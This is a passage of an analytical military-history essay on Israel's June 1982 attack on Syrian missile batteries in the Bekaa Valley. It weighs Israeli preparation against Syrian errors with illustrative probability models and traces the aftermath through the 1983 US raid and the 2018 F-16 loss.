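Israel also held repeated exercises on its northern border. Clarke's group reports that these were rehearsals for the invasion, held over the 13 months before it. Syria stopped making any credible response after the fifth, and the invasion began as what looked like the ninth. Each false alarm forces the defender's troops to leave their normal work, disperse and stay awake. After enough of them, commanders start to treat the next one as another exercise, and the attacker can use the same movements for a real attack.

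Ewig calls this "alert fatigue", but he applies the term to the Palestinians, who had prepared for an Israeli attack on perhaps four earlier occasions. Their leader, Yasser Arafat, was reportedly outside Lebanon the day before the invasion. Ewig gives other reasons for the Syrians' surprise. They accepted Israel's assurances that it wanted only to push the Palestinians back from the border, and they seem to have thought their missiles would not be attacked.

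Alarm fatigue may therefore have kept Syria from dispersing its batteries before the invasion on 6 June, but it explains less about the attack on 9 June. By that afternoon, Syrian and Israeli troops had been fighting for two days and Syria had reinforced its missiles, so its commanders could no longer have mistaken Israeli movements for an exercise. The drones that had flown over the valley for a year probably did more to dull the missile crews' reactions.

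### Planned excess

The plan was complicated and could have gone wrong in many places. Clarke's group writes that it needed every component to be completely effective. Taken literally, that would be a serious weakness. If a plan has five parts that must all work, and each has a 95 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has only a 77 per cent chance.

Ivry doubled the power and number of the jammers and used twice as much chaff as the air force's analysts had calculated was necessary. Such calculations depend on guesses about the opponent's equipment and behaviour, and the extra jamming and chaff allowed for wrong guesses. He also required two verifications that each battery was destroyed, in case a damaged one was mistaken for a wreck and opened fire later.

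The squadron had orders to drop four $1 million bombs on each battery, according to The Jerusalem Post.

To calculate the benefit with invented numbers, suppose that each attack has a 0.8 chance of disabling a battery and that the attacks are independent. A battery then survives *k* attacks with probability 0.2^*k*, and the chance of disabling all 19 batteries by attacking each one *k* times is (1 − 0.2^*k*)^19.

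| Attacks on each battery | Chance of disabling one battery | Chance of disabling all 19 | Average number left working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.014 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

*Illustrative figures, not estimates of what happened in 1982.*

If a weapon works four times out of five, one attack on each battery has only about a one in seventy chance of silencing them all. A second attack on each battery raises that chance to nearly one in two. A planner who needs every battery silenced might therefore ask for what looks like a wasteful number of bombs.

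Real attacks on the same battery are not independent, however, because one mistake can spoil all of them. If a battery has moved, four bombs on its old position are no better than one. Suppose that each recorded position has a one in twenty chance of being wrong. The chance that all 19 are right is then 0.38, and no number of bombs can raise the chance of destroying every battery above that. Tracking the batteries on the morning of the attack would help more than doubling the number of bombs.

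Some mistakes would affect every battery at once. If Syria had switched all its SA-6 radars to frequencies that Israel had never recorded, the jamming might have failed across the whole valley. Shared risks like this can make both complete success and complete failure more likely. In the extreme case, where all the attacks succeed or fail together, a single attack per battery would disable all 19 with probability 0.8 and none with probability 0.2. The near-perfect result of 9 June is weaker evidence of a safe plan than it looks, because a plan with one large hidden risk would also have produced it most of the time.

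The best protection against a shared mistake is a backup that works differently, and Barber's squadron had one. About half of its crews trained for the new kind of attack, while the rest were to bomb the sites by traditional methods if the new one failed. The traditional attack would have lost more aircraft, but a fault in the new weapons or in the plan for using them would not have stopped it.

Ivry had less in reserve than the rule of four bombs per battery implies. Nineteen batteries would need 76 bombs, the loads of 38 Phantoms. Stephens and *Weapons and Warfare* both put 24 Phantoms in the opening strike, enough for 12 batteries at that rate. Other aircraft and the artillery had to make up the difference. Ivry also did not wait for his second verification of every battery, and ended the attack with six verified only once.

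### Can the winners be trusted on why they won?

Nearly all the evidence for this case comes from Israelis who took part in the programme. Ivry, Sela, Barber, Amir and Yitzhaki describe their own work. Clarke's group drew partly on interviews with Israeli officials, and Israel's armed forces published Finkel's study. These accounts agree on the main points and may well be accurate, but people who have spent nine years on a project are likely to believe that it made a difference.

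Success makes a plan look better in hindsight, and the air force's own confidence beforehand is also a poor guide to how good its preparations were, since that confidence was badly wrong in 1973. In *פיתוח המענה לטילי הקרקע-אוויר ולתקיפת שדות תעופה ממלחמת ההתשה למלחמת יום הכיפורים*, a Hebrew study of the air force's preparations from 1970 to 1973, Finkel (2022) argues that it went into the October war with considerable confidence in its ability to deal with missiles, despite some unease about how little it knew of the SA-6. Peled, who commanded the air force until October 1977, was confident again a few years later. JTA reported that he told a press conference, while still commander, that he believed there was an answer to the SA-6 and that the air force had learned the lessons of the war, but nobody tested that claim at the time.

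According to The Jerusalem Post, some of the pilots doubted in 1982 that the attack would work, including Dan Halutz, who later commanded the air force. If it had failed, historians could have cited the doubled chaff and jamming as proof that the planners never trusted their own figures.

Sela's memory of the battle is just as ambiguous, because either good preparation or a weak opponent could explain why he found the mission simple. He told Weapons and Warfare that, compared with what he had planned for, it was "one of the simplest missions I ever oversaw". He let the planned bombing continue after the first aircraft had succeeded, because any change might have caused confusion.

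Israel also chose when to attack in 1982, because it started the war and Ivry could put off the attack until he liked the conditions. The air force had prepared before 1973 too, but it never got the 48 hours it had planned on because Egypt and Syria attacked first. Clary reports that the Israelis warned against drawing general lessons, since the operation was small, they knew where most of the batteries were, and they had both greater numbers and the initiative throughout. Some of the success Ivry credits to nine years of work may have come from attacking first. The two causes are hard to separate, because a plan that depends on months of observation and exact timing is most useful to the side that attacks first.

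The best reply to these doubts is how Israel responded when five new batteries appeared. They increased the number of targets by more than a third and stood where no Israeli pilot had rehearsed an attack, yet Ivry's staff added them to the plan within about a day. Memorising the original 14 positions would not have made this possible. The air force needed drones to find the new sites, a planning system that could reassign aircraft and weapons, and crews who had practised a method they could use anywhere. The 1974 document had called for these things, so crediting preparation is not just hindsight.

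Even so, Ivry had time to adjust, since by his own account he had waited a day to see the new layout. The five new batteries were also SA-6s, a type whose signals Israel had been recording for months. The various counts of destroyed batteries do not show whether these five fared any better than the rest. Ivry's staff proved that they could cope with more batteries in new places. Their preparation would have faced a harder test if the Syrian crews had kept their radars off or ignored the decoys, but on 9 June most crews switched on their radars and responded to the decoys.

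## The case that Syrian mistakes decided it

Several American officers who studied the battle in the 1980s thought the Syrians had made the attack far easier than it should have been. They agreed that Israel had prepared well, but it had prepared against batteries that stayed in one place and transmitted freely. If the batteries had moved and kept their radars off, much of what Israel knew about them would have been out of date or missing when the attack began.

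### Two errors before the battle

Clary writes that Israel designed its plan to exploit two Syrian mistakes. He thinks the more basic one was leaving mobile SA-6 batteries dug in for over a year, which let Israel plot each battery's position precisely.

The other mistake was poor emission control. Syrian crews switched on their radars often and used more of them than they needed when practising engagements. Each transmission gave Israel another signal for its library. Crews have to practise, but the Syrians could have used fewer radars, trained deep inside Syria or kept some frequencies for wartime.

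Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, had a third complaint. Hurley's *The Bekaa Valley Air Battle, June 1982* quotes him from a 1987 magazine article as saying that the Syrians kept their radars on low ground, when higher sites were available, because "they didn't want to dig latrines". This explanation is doubtful, because the troops and the highway that the missiles protected were also in the valley. But the low ground did limit the radars' view. If a ridge 10 kilometres away rises 1,000 metres above a radar, the radar can detect an aircraft 30 kilometres away only if it is more than 3,000 metres above the radar. Clarke and his colleagues report that the Phantoms flew in low behind rugged terrain, which hid them in this way.

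The best evidence that moving the batteries would have helped is Israel's failed raid of 7 October 1973. By 1982, however, Israel had drones to follow them, so moving would have protected them less.

A simple model shows how much less. Suppose a battery is equally likely to leave in any hour and stays in one place for *m* hours on average. The chance that it is still there *t* hours after Israel records its position is then e^(−*t*/*m*). Suppose also that each move takes half an hour, during which the battery cannot fire.

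| Average stay | Still there after 10 hours | Still there after 15 minutes | Share of time unable to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.66 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 12 hours | 0.43 | 0.98 | 4% |
| 4 hours | 0.08 | 0.94 | 11% |
| 1 hour | Almost 0 | 0.78 | 33% |

*Illustrative figures, not estimates of what happened in 1982.*

If Israel's information was ten hours old, a battery that moved every 12 hours would escape more than half the time. The same battery would escape only about one time in fifty if a drone had seen it 15 minutes earlier. Moving every hour would raise its chance of escape to about one in five, but would keep it out of action for a third of the day. A drone might also follow the battery to its new position.

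Moving the batteries would therefore not have been enough by 1982 unless Syria could also keep the drones from tracking them. Poor emission control may have done more damage than the failure to move, although Clary ranks it second. Drones could still find a battery after it moved, but they could record a radar's frequency only if it transmitted.

### What Soviet doctrine recommended

Syria had Soviet missiles, and Soviet officers had already published advice on protecting them. Hurley summarises a 1981 article by Colonel A. Korytko in *Soviet Military Review*, which recommended alternate firing positions, dummy sites, ambushes, and regular moves by mobile missiles to confuse enemy intelligence. Hurley finds it ironic that the Syrians ignored this advice, since critics usually accused them of following Soviet doctrine too strictly.

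In a missile ambush, the crew keeps its radar off until an aircraft is close, fires, and then moves to another position. This shortens the time the radar has to transmit. An SA-6 crew takes about 23 seconds to react, and its missile needs about 17 more to reach an aircraft 10 kilometres away, so the radar transmits for about 40 seconds. At full range it would have to transmit for about a minute. If a Phantom 35 kilometres away launched an anti-radiation missile as soon as the radar came on, and that missile flew as fast as the SA-6's, it would arrive after 58 seconds, when a radar engaging at full range would still be transmitting but one used in an ambush would already be off.

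This calculation favours the crew because it assumes that no drone has already found the battery and that jamming does not delay the shot. It still shows that the SA-6 could have been more dangerous in 1982 if Syria had used it differently.

Dummy sites would have made Israel waste bombs if it could not tell them from real batteries. One dummy for each of the 19 real batteries would have given Israel 38 targets. The 24 Phantoms in the opening strike carried enough bombs for 12 sites at four bombs per site, and only about six of those 12 would have been real. But Israel could have identified the dummies if the real sites alone transmitted, as they would have done through a year of careless practice. Dummy sites would therefore have needed emission control, just as moving the batteries would have needed concealment.

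Korytko's article is weak evidence for what Syria should have done. Its title, *Battalion Air Defense on the Defensive*, suggests that he may have been writing about smaller units than the network in the Bekaa. The article also doesn't show what Soviet advisers taught in Damascus. Ivry, in *Airpower in 20th Century*, describes the dense missile defence in the valley as a Soviet doctrine. Syria may therefore have followed the part of Soviet practice that called for many missiles of different types but neglected the part about hiding and moving them.

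Syria could not have moved all 19 batteries quickly anyway, because some used the older SA-2 and SA-3 systems, which take far longer to move than the SA-6. Clarke's group counted 40 to 60 SA-6 launchers with 180 missiles in total, which makes 15 batteries at twelve missiles each and leaves four with the older systems. Those systems had far fewer missiles, with one on each of 12 SA-2 launchers and about 21 across 7 SA-3 launchers. The complaint about wasted mobility therefore applies to about 15 batteries.

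### Why the batteries stayed in view

Syria had a political reason to leave its missiles where Israel could see them, because it wanted them to deter an attack and hidden missiles would have been a poor deterrent. Clary adds that after the SA-6's success in 1973, the Syrians thought Israel would consider an attack on the sites too risky. After the invasion began, Syria reinforced its forces in Lebanon, including the missiles, which Hurley describes as another deterrent gesture.

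This helps explain the year in fixed positions, but not the last two days. Israeli and Syrian troops were fighting by 7 June, so every Syrian commander had reason to doubt that deterrence would hold. Syria could have scattered its SA-6 batteries that night or the next. Instead, it brought five more into the valley and left them where drones could find them in daylight. If one decision lost the battle, it was probably this failure to change from a peacetime display to a wartime deployment.

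### Errors during the battle

Clary also blames the missile crews for poor firing discipline and for failing to tell decoys from aircraft. A crew had little time to decide, but even a minority that held its fire could have made a difference. If five of the 15 SA-6 crews had ignored the decoys, they would have had 60 missiles left when the Phantoms arrived, enough for 20 to 30 engagements. The Israelis would still have had jamming and artillery, but they could not have counted on the launchers being empty.

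If Clarke's group was right that every part of the plan had to work, Syria had to spoil only one part, for instance by moving its batteries out of view or holding its fire. Ivry's extra jammers and chaff gave him some protection against this, but neither would have helped him find a battery that had disappeared.

The withdrawal of the Syrian fighters and the late smoke screens mattered less to the missile crews. Syrian fighters already in the air might have threatened the drones or the Boeing 707, but Israeli fighters were waiting for them. The smoke mostly marked sites that Israel had already located.

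Dependence on ground controllers did more harm, but mainly to the pilots. Clarke's group reports that some pilots sent to attack Israeli troops could not navigate at low altitude and had to climb to get their bearings, which exposed them to Israeli fighters. Jamming and false messages confused others so much that they levelled off and flew straight for home. Hurley quotes an unnamed senior Israeli air force officer as saying that Syria would have lost just as badly with the best fighter in the world, because of the way its pilots flew.

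### How good is the evidence?

Neither Clary nor Hurley blames only the Syrians. Clary calls the result a victory of the Israeli system over the Syrian one. Hurley, then a cadet at the US Air Force Academy, thinks Syrian deficiencies were as important as Israel's advantages in equipment and manpower. Both men were writing for American officers who might have to fight the Soviet Union, and Hurley in particular worried that these officers would expect Soviet crews to make the same mistakes as the Syrians. He pointed out that the Warsaw Pact had more mobile missiles than Syria and more competent crews.

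The evidence for this case comes from only a few sources. Clary took the two basic errors from a 1983 article in *Air Defense Artillery* by Charles Mayo, a US Army major. Hurley cites the same article on the batteries that never moved, so his agreement with Clary is not independent confirmation. Mayo was writing for missile operators, who might have preferred to blame the Syrian crews rather than missile defence in general.

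Benjamin Lambeth's 1984 RAND study, *Moscow's Lessons from the 1982 Lebanon Air War*, is the source of Clary's criticism of the crews' firing discipline, the Israeli warning against general lessons that Clary repeats, and the Israeli officer's remark about Syrian pilots. The study reviews Soviet impressions of the Israeli air operations and evaluates a 1983 article on the air battles from a Soviet air force monthly. That article is better evidence of how Soviet airmen explained the loss of so many fighters than of why the missile crews failed.

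Syria disagreed that its own mistakes had decided the outcome. Hurley reports that Mustafa Tlas, the Syrian defence minister, told President Assad that the ground-to-air missiles had been useless. Syria wanted better weapons from Moscow, so it had an obvious reason to blame the old ones. The Soviet Union sent newer missiles with Soviet crews, which suggests it was unhappy with both the weapons and the people using them.

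In the May 1984 memorandum that the CIA later released, analysts from several American intelligence agencies mostly blamed Syrian personnel. They wrote that officers owed their careers more to religion, family connections and political reliability than to professional skill. Most conscripts came from the countryside and had little education. The analysts also thought that Syria's habit of blaming Soviet weapons would keep it from correcting its own problems. They noted that its pilots were still training in the rigid tactics that had failed in 1982.

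If the analysts were right, the Syrian crews would have needed more than a different order from Damascus to perform better. A commander can give the order to move a battery in a few minutes, but it takes years to train crews to hold their fire under attack and officers to act without instructions. Some evidence suggests that the Syrians could improve faster. After American air attacks in Lebanon on 4 December 1983, The New York Times' *U.S. Analysts Upgrade Opinion of Syrian Units* (1983) reported that American and NATO intelligence specialists had a more favourable view of Syrian forces. However, Syria had received new equipment by then, which may explain part of the improvement.

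### A limited war in a small valley

In the same memorandum, the American analysts wrote that Israel had learned little new from the whole campaign, on land, at sea or in the air, because "major lessons are not normally drawn from minor wars". They added that some Israeli tactics from Lebanon would not suit open warfare on the Golan Heights, because of the terrain and other factors.

The remark is too general to settle much about the attack on the missiles, and the analysts did not keep to it strictly themselves. Elsewhere in the memorandum they drew a large lesson from a minor war, writing that the air war had convincingly shown that Arab air defences, whether on the ground or in the air, posed little threat to Israeli superiority.

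The battle's special conditions are a better reason for caution. Hurley compares the valley and its surroundings in size to Luxembourg, about 2,600 square kilometres. He notes that American pilots, unlike the Israelis, could not fly reconnaissance over the ground they might have to attack, such as Czechoslovakia or East Germany. Clarke's group expected American forces to enter a war with little time to plan and no chance to lull the enemy with repeated exercises.

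Israel's advantage in numbers is less certain. Hurley puts the ratio of Israeli to Syrian aircraft at about three to two, but the CIA's *Israel-Lebanon* (1983), a set of talking points from ten months after the battle, describes the numbers of fighters as fairly balanced. The two comparisons may cover different aircraft, for example all those available in one and only those that fought in the other. Either way, numbers probably mattered less than the initiative.

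The small size of the area partly counts against the view that Syria lost the battle through its own mistakes, because it made those mistakes harder to avoid. If 19 batteries were spread evenly over 2,600 square kilometres, each would have about 137 square kilometres, a square less than 12 kilometres across. Much of that ground is mountain, and heavy missile vehicles need roads. Even a disciplined crew would have had few places to go, with drones always overhead and artillery within range. It would have had a better chance in a larger country with more roads and cover.

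### What Israel did with the mistakes

Batteries that had just moved were not safe either. Five of the 19 had arrived only a day or so earlier. Clary counts 17 of the 19 destroyed, and if his figure is right, Israel destroyed at least three of those five. By Ivry's count, all five could have been among the six that were only paralysed, but none of them was still transmitting at the end. Later histories also report that Israel destroyed four more newly arrived batteries the next day.

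This is good evidence that a single move was not enough. It is weaker evidence that moving every night and hiding before dawn would have failed, because the five batteries seem to have driven to new positions and then stayed there in the open.

Finding the Syrian mistakes was part of Israel's preparation. Israel could exploit Syrian habits only because it had watched the valley for a year and built decoys that looked like attacking jets. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the air force with "careful exploitation of adversary weaknesses", which attributes the result partly to each side. In its 1983 talking points, the CIA gave most of the credit to Israel. It found the Israelis superior in every critical category and wrote that they had applied lessons from 1973 and from four years of skirmishes with Syrian aircraft. But those remarks concern the air battle, where the missile crews' conduct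 hardly mattered.

The attack plan also predated the Syrian deployment in the Bekaa, so the planners cannot have started from the habits of these crews. Still, they might reasonably have expected SA-6 crews to stay in one place, because armies in the region had often dug these mobile missiles in.

Israel's drones and Syria's failure to move its batteries would each be enough to explain how Israel knew where the batteries were. In the model of moving batteries, only the ratio of *t*, the age of the information, to *m*, the time between moves, matters. Israel made *t* very small by sending drones, and Syria made *m* very large by leaving its batteries in place. A battery that stays in place for a year is easy to find even with information ten hours old, and drones can find most batteries that move twice a day. Syria would therefore have saved very few batteries by moving them more often if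 it had changed nothing else.

Israeli preparation and Syrian mistakes are harder to separate for frequencies and decoys, because the results depended on what the Syrian crews did. Israeli receivers could record only the signals the crews transmitted, and decoys could empty the launchers only if the crews fired. Better Israeli equipment could encourage the crews to transmit and fire, but could not guarantee that they would.

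### Would a disciplined defender have survived?

The two sides of the argument therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about what would have happened if disciplined crews had used the same missiles in the same valley.

A battery that hides with its radar off may survive for weeks, but it does not keep aircraft away while it is hiding, so it has to fire sometimes to affect the war. Suppose that 15 SA-6 batteries each carried out one ambush a day and that one in ten brought down an aircraft. Israel would have lost one or two aircraft a day, compared with about 17 a day at the start of the 1973 war. Such losses would have forced its pilots to be careful, but would hardly have stopped them from supporting an army that needed them for only a few more days.

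With these invented but fairly modest numbers, discipline would have saved many of the batteries but not the Syrian position in Lebanon. But if half of the ambushes had worked instead, Israel would have lost seven or eight aircraft a day, and its government might have stopped the campaign.

The two explanations can be compared by what they predict for other battles.

| Attacker | Defender | If preparation decides | If the defender's mistakes decide |
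|---|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | Careless | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Well prepared | Disciplined | Defender saves some batteries but cannot stop the aircraft | Most batteries survive and remain a serious threat |
| Hurried | Careless | Attack fails or costs many aircraft | Attack succeeds |
| Hurried | Disciplined | Attack fails | Attack fails |

The June 1982 attack cannot show whether Israeli preparation or Syrian mistakes decided the outcome, because Israel was well prepared and the Syrians were careless, and either could explain the success. The failed raid of 7 October 1973 has the same problem, since the attack was hurried and the batteries had moved. A better test would be a prepared attacker against crews who control their transmissions, as Serbia's did in 1999, or a hurried attacker against crews who do not.

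## How long the advantage lasted

Syria began replacing its batteries within a day. Israeli aircraft returned to the Bekaa on 10 June. According to JTA's *Israel Hits Syrian Missiles Again*, a military spokesman said they had to knock out batteries that had replaced the ones they attacked the day before.

This fits a third view of the battle, in which Israel won one round of a continuing contest. On this view, the argument over Israeli preparation and Syrian mistakes matters less than how long Syria needed to find an effective answer. That is hard to date because Syria had launchers in the valley again overnight but took much longer to threaten Israeli aircraft with them.

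### Syrian missiles in Lebanon, June to September 1982

Syria's first known success after the battle was an ambush. It had just moved new batteries into Lebanon when a missile shot down an Israeli Phantom circling in the area. Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the missile came from inside Syria. He ordered an immediate strike on the new batteries, but their crews hid them in villages while drones followed them. His pilots waited for the batteries to leave the villages to avoid bombing homes, and he believes they hit three of the four.

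The magazine dates the ambush to two weeks after the battle, in late June. But JTA's *Heavy Fighting Around Beirut* (1982), a bulletin of 26 July, reports that Israel had destroyed newly deployed Syrian batteries the day before and admitted losing one Phantom. The details match so closely that both sources are probably describing the same ambush. If so, the later date is more reliable, because the bulletin appeared almost at once and the magazine interviewed Ivry some twenty years later. Syria then took about six and a half weeks after the battle to shoot down an Israeli aircraft with a missile battery. Only Ivry says that Israel hit three of the four batteries, as the bulletin doesn't give a number.

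The ambush shows that some Syrian commanders had changed their methods. They fired from across the border, which Ivry had not let his fighters cross in pursuit on 9 June, and they hid the batteries in Lebanon among houses, where Israel hesitated to bomb. Both moves made Israel's task harder and required no new equipment. But if Ivry's count is right, Syria lost three batteries in exchange for one aircraft, a rate of loss it couldn't have sustained for long.

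Syria next tried the SA-9, a short-range system with four missiles on a light vehicle. The missiles need no guiding radar, so Israel could not defeat them by jamming or with anti-radiation missiles. JTA's *Israeli Planes Destroy Four Syrian Sam Missiles in Lebanon* (1982) reports that on 9 September Israeli aircraft destroyed one of these vehicles near the ceasefire line, about six miles east of Bhamdoun on the Beirut–Damascus highway. A few days later they destroyed another at the same spot, the third there in less than a week, and all the aircraft returned safely, according to JTA's *Israeli Planes Destroy Syrian Missiles After 3 Israeli Soldiers Are Killed* (1982).

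Putting a third launcher where Israel had just destroyed two suggests that some Syrian forces had not learned to keep moving their launchers, though Syria may have had a good reason to defend that stretch of road. Three months after the battle, Israel could still destroy the missiles it found in Lebanon with few losses.

### What the Soviet Union sent

On the day of the attack, President Assad sent his defence minister, Mustafa Tlas, to Moscow to ask for Soviet air cover. The Soviet government refused, but it prepared to send large amounts of equipment. The Heritage Foundation's *As Israel and the Arabs Battle, Moscow Collects the Dividends* (1983) estimates that the Soviet Union had delivered about $1.5 billion worth by May 1983. The foundation is a conservative American think tank that wanted a tougher policy towards Moscow, so its judgements of the threat call for some caution. The May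 1984 memorandum that the CIA later released lists similar deliveries.

| Delivery | What Syria could gain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements for all aircraft lost in Lebanon, and at least two squadrons of new MiG-23s | A full-sized fighter force | Too few trained pilots |
| New radars and Vektor-2, an automated command system | Faster warning, and control of many batteries together | Useful only with better tactics |
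| Two SA-5 missile units with Soviet crews | A threat to large aircraft up to about 240 kilometres away | An old design, weak against low-flying aircraft |
| At least nine launchers for SS-21 surface-to-surface rockets | A way to hit targets on the ground without using aircraft | Few launchers |

The SA-5 missile was the most important change for the air contest. The Soviets had designed it in the early 1960s to protect cities from high-flying bombers. According to the Heritage Foundation, Soviet crews ran two SA-5 sites, near Damascus and Homs, each with at least 20 missiles and smaller missile batteries to protect it against low-level attack.

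A fighter could usually avoid the SA-5 by flying low, because the Earth's curve hides it from a distant radar. A ground radar's maximum detection distance in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres, which gives about 70 kilometres for an aircraft at 300 metres. To be visible at the missile's full range of 240 kilometres, an aircraft must fly above about 3,400 metres, or higher if there are mountains in between.

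Israel's support aircraft could not easily hide in this way. An E-2C radar aircraft or a Boeing 707 full of receivers and jammers has to fly high to do its job, and neither can turn as sharply as a fighter. Damascus is only about 80 kilometres from the Mediterranean, so the missiles could reach about 150 kilometres out to sea, where these aircraft could previously have flown safely.

Moving a jammer back makes it less useful because this lengthens the burn-through range, the distance at which a radar can detect an attacking aircraft despite the jamming. That range grows with the square root of the jammer's distance from the radar. If the 707 has to jam from 240 kilometres instead of 80, its signal at the radar is a ninth as strong, and the radar can detect the attacking aircraft about 1.7 times as far away. The SA-5 could therefore help an SA-6 battery in the Bekaa just by forcing the 707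 to stay farther away.

Israel could try to destroy the SA-5 sites, but that would mean killing Soviet soldiers. Moscow had given Egypt the same kind of protection in 1970, when it sent 12,000 to 15,000 air-defence specialists. Its force in Syria was much smaller, with 4,500 to 5,000 troops and technicians of all kinds, but an attack on it could still draw in the Soviet Union.

The Heritage Foundation called the missiles a "sword of Damocles" over northern Israel, though it conceded that modern jamming might defeat them. The CIA and its partner agencies thought the SA-5s and SS-21s were of marginal value to Syria's armed forces and that Moscow had sent them mainly to repair its relations with Damascus. The agencies had better information and less reason to exaggerate. But a weapon of little value in battle can still make an opponent more careful, particularly when attacking it risks war with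 a superpower. The earliest good date for a partial Syrian answer is the arrival of the SA-5s, at most eleven months after the battle. Soviet crews controlled those missiles, however, so Syria could not count on using them whenever it liked.

### Syria replaced its losses faster than it corrected its mistakes

Syria would lose its replacement launchers too if crews left them in the open. In May 1984 the American analysts found few signs that Syria had adopted new tactics or doctrine. They expected Israel to stay superior for the next five years and "probably widen the gap", with Syria matching it only in numbers. Even if Syria replaced every lost aircraft, it would need years to train enough pilots.

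The Syrian military still blamed its Soviet weapons. It thought its ground forces had done reasonably well and would have done better if the air force and air defences had not failed. Soviet officials replied that the Syrians were incompetent, and compared Syrian pilots unfavourably with the Vietnamese who had fought the Americans.

Syria distrusted its supplier, and the analysts thought it would have preferred Western equipment and training. But changing over would have been slow and expensive, with another war against Israel likely. Syria also could not be sure that Western governments would support it fully or for long.

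The Vektor-2 system, which linked Syria's air defences, could have helped to correct one of the mistakes of 1982. In such a network, a crew can leave its radar off while other radars watch for aircraft, then switch it on only to fire. That would make emission control much less dangerous for the crew, but it works only if the crew trusts the warning and Israel cannot jam the link. The analysts also wrote that Syria still had to develop tactics for its new equipment.

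Their forecast is hard to check because Israel and Syria did not fight another full-scale battle between aircraft and missile batteries between June 1982 and 1987. Syria did increase its numbers, and by 1987 it had about 95 missile batteries, five times as many as Israel attacked on 9 June. The ambush in July 1982 suggests that some Syrian units learned more than an assessment of the whole force would show.

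### Changing the kind of contest

Syria could also try to make Israel's air superiority matter less by relying on surface-to-surface rockets. Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Syrian defence minister expected the next war to be a "surface-to-surface war and not the surface-to-air war anymore". A rocket crew has to survive only until it fires, whereas an air-defence crew may have to keep aircraft away from a valley for days. The rocket launcher also has no tracking radar for an anti-radiation missile to home in on. Israel's drones and bombers would still be useful against rocket crews, but much of its jamming equipment would not.

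"That's when they started to buy the Scuds," Ivry said, meaning Syria and Iraq. The Scud is a Soviet ballistic missile with a range of about 300 kilometres. He overstated the battle's influence, because Arab armies had wanted such missiles for years. The Soviet Union had reportedly delivered some to Egypt during the 1973 war, and Syria had its own before 1982. Iraq was at war with Iran and had good reasons to buy missiles unrelated to the Bekaa. The SS-21s support his argument better, since Syria received them within two years of its defeat, but the American analysts attributed that delivery mainly to Moscow's diplomacy.

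The battle may still have strengthened Syria's interest in rockets. If so, Israel's advantage in the air lost some of its value even though Syria had not overcome it. But rockets did little for Syrian troops under air attack in Lebanon, and the launchers needed protection from Israeli aircraft. Syria therefore had to keep competing in air defence while it turned to rockets.

### The American raid of December 1983

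The United States made the first large air attack on Syrian air defences after 1982. American troops were in Beirut as part of the Multinational Force, a Western peacekeeping force. On 3 December 1983, Syrian gunners fired on American reconnaissance aircraft, and the next morning the US Navy sent 28 aircraft from two carriers to bomb Syrian positions in the mountains east of Beirut. The Syrians shot down two of them, killing one airman and capturing another. Iddon (2025) writes in *In 1983, A U.S. Navy Strike Package Got Bloodied And Humiliated* that the Navy failed where Israel had succeeded.

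Accounts of the raid usually blame haste. The carrier launch had been planned for later in the day, but orders from higher up moved it forward by several hours. Some aircraft took off with only part of their bomb load, and the crews attacked with the low morning sun in their eyes. They flew within reach of guns and short-range heat-seeking missiles, which do not depend on radar guidance. Israel's jammers and library of radar signals would have given the Navy little protection against these weapons.

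The Americans lost two of their 28 aircraft, about 7 per cent, compared with Israel's loss rate of 4.1 per cent in the first three days of the 1973 war. These numbers are too small to show that the Syrians had become more dangerous than they were in 1973, because at the 1973 rate a raid by 28 aircraft would lose two or more about a third of the time. But if the risk to each aircraft had been only 1 per cent, a raid of that size would lose two or more only about 3 per cent of the time. So the Americans probably did face much more danger than the Israelis had on 9 June.

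The raid comes close to the test of a hurried attacker against a careless defender, and its failure is some evidence that preparation matters. It is weaker evidence that Syria had recovered from its defeat, because the Syrian crews did not have to hide their radars, recognise decoys or coordinate a dozen batteries, all of which they had done badly in 1982. They had the much easier task of shooting at low-flying aircraft with guns and heat-seeking missiles.

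Syria gained more politically than the loss of two aircraft would suggest. It released the captured airman in January 1984. American intelligence agencies warned their government not to take the release as a sign that Syria was backing down (CIA, *Implications of the Military Balance of Power in Lebanon*, 1984). They thought Syria wanted the Multinational Force to leave and expected calls for withdrawal to grow in the countries that had sent troops.

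### The F-16 lost in 2018

On 10 February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had flown in from Syria, and eight Israeli F-16s attacked the Syrian air base that Israel said had launched it. Syrian crews fired 13 missiles at the F-16s. One hit a jet, which crashed in northern Israel, injuring both crew members. The jet had been flying high to check the results of the strike, and Israeli investigators found that the crew had not taken proper evasive action.

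Israel had already lost aircraft over Lebanon after the 1982 battle when Syria shot down an Israeli F-16 in February 2018, although many reports called the F-16 the first Israeli jet lost to an enemy since 1982. A missile brought down an Israeli aircraft during a raid on Palestinian bases near Sidon in October 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Israeli Jet Shot Down in Lebanon Raid; Pilot Seized* described it as the first lost over Lebanon in three years, which implies another loss in about 1983. Neither loss is strong evidence about Syria's large radar-guided batteries, since the 1986 aircraft was attacking Palestinian guerrillas, but they show that Israeli aircraft could still be shot down in the almost 36 years between the battle and the loss of the F-16.

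The missile that hit the F-16 was an SA-5, a type designed in the early 1960s that Soviet crews had brought to Syria after the battle. American writers in 1983 had thought fighters fairly safe from it, but this crew had given up the protection of low altitude. The SA-5 was still dangerous to an aircraft flying high if its crew made a mistake.

The one hit did not change who controlled the air. Syrian crews fired 14 more missiles at the Israeli aircraft that attacked later the same day and shot none of them down, so only one of their 27 missiles succeeded. Israel bombed twelve targets, including Syrian air-defence sites. The damage is uncertain, because Israel's military first said it had destroyed three batteries and a day later said it had destroyed nearly half of Syria's air defences. That September a Syrian crew firing at Israeli jets hit a Russian reconnaissance aircraft by mistake and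 killed all 15 people on board. Syrian crews evidently still had trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, a problem Syria had avoided in 1982 by keeping its own fighters on the ground so that missile crews could fire at anything in the air.

The gap between 1982 and 2018 also does not show how long the methods of 9 June stayed effective. For much of that time Israeli aircraft rarely attacked targets inside Syria, so Syrian crews had few chances to shoot at them. By 2018 Israel had newer aircraft and weapons, and Syria had been through seven years of civil war.

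### Did the battle help to bring about glasnost?

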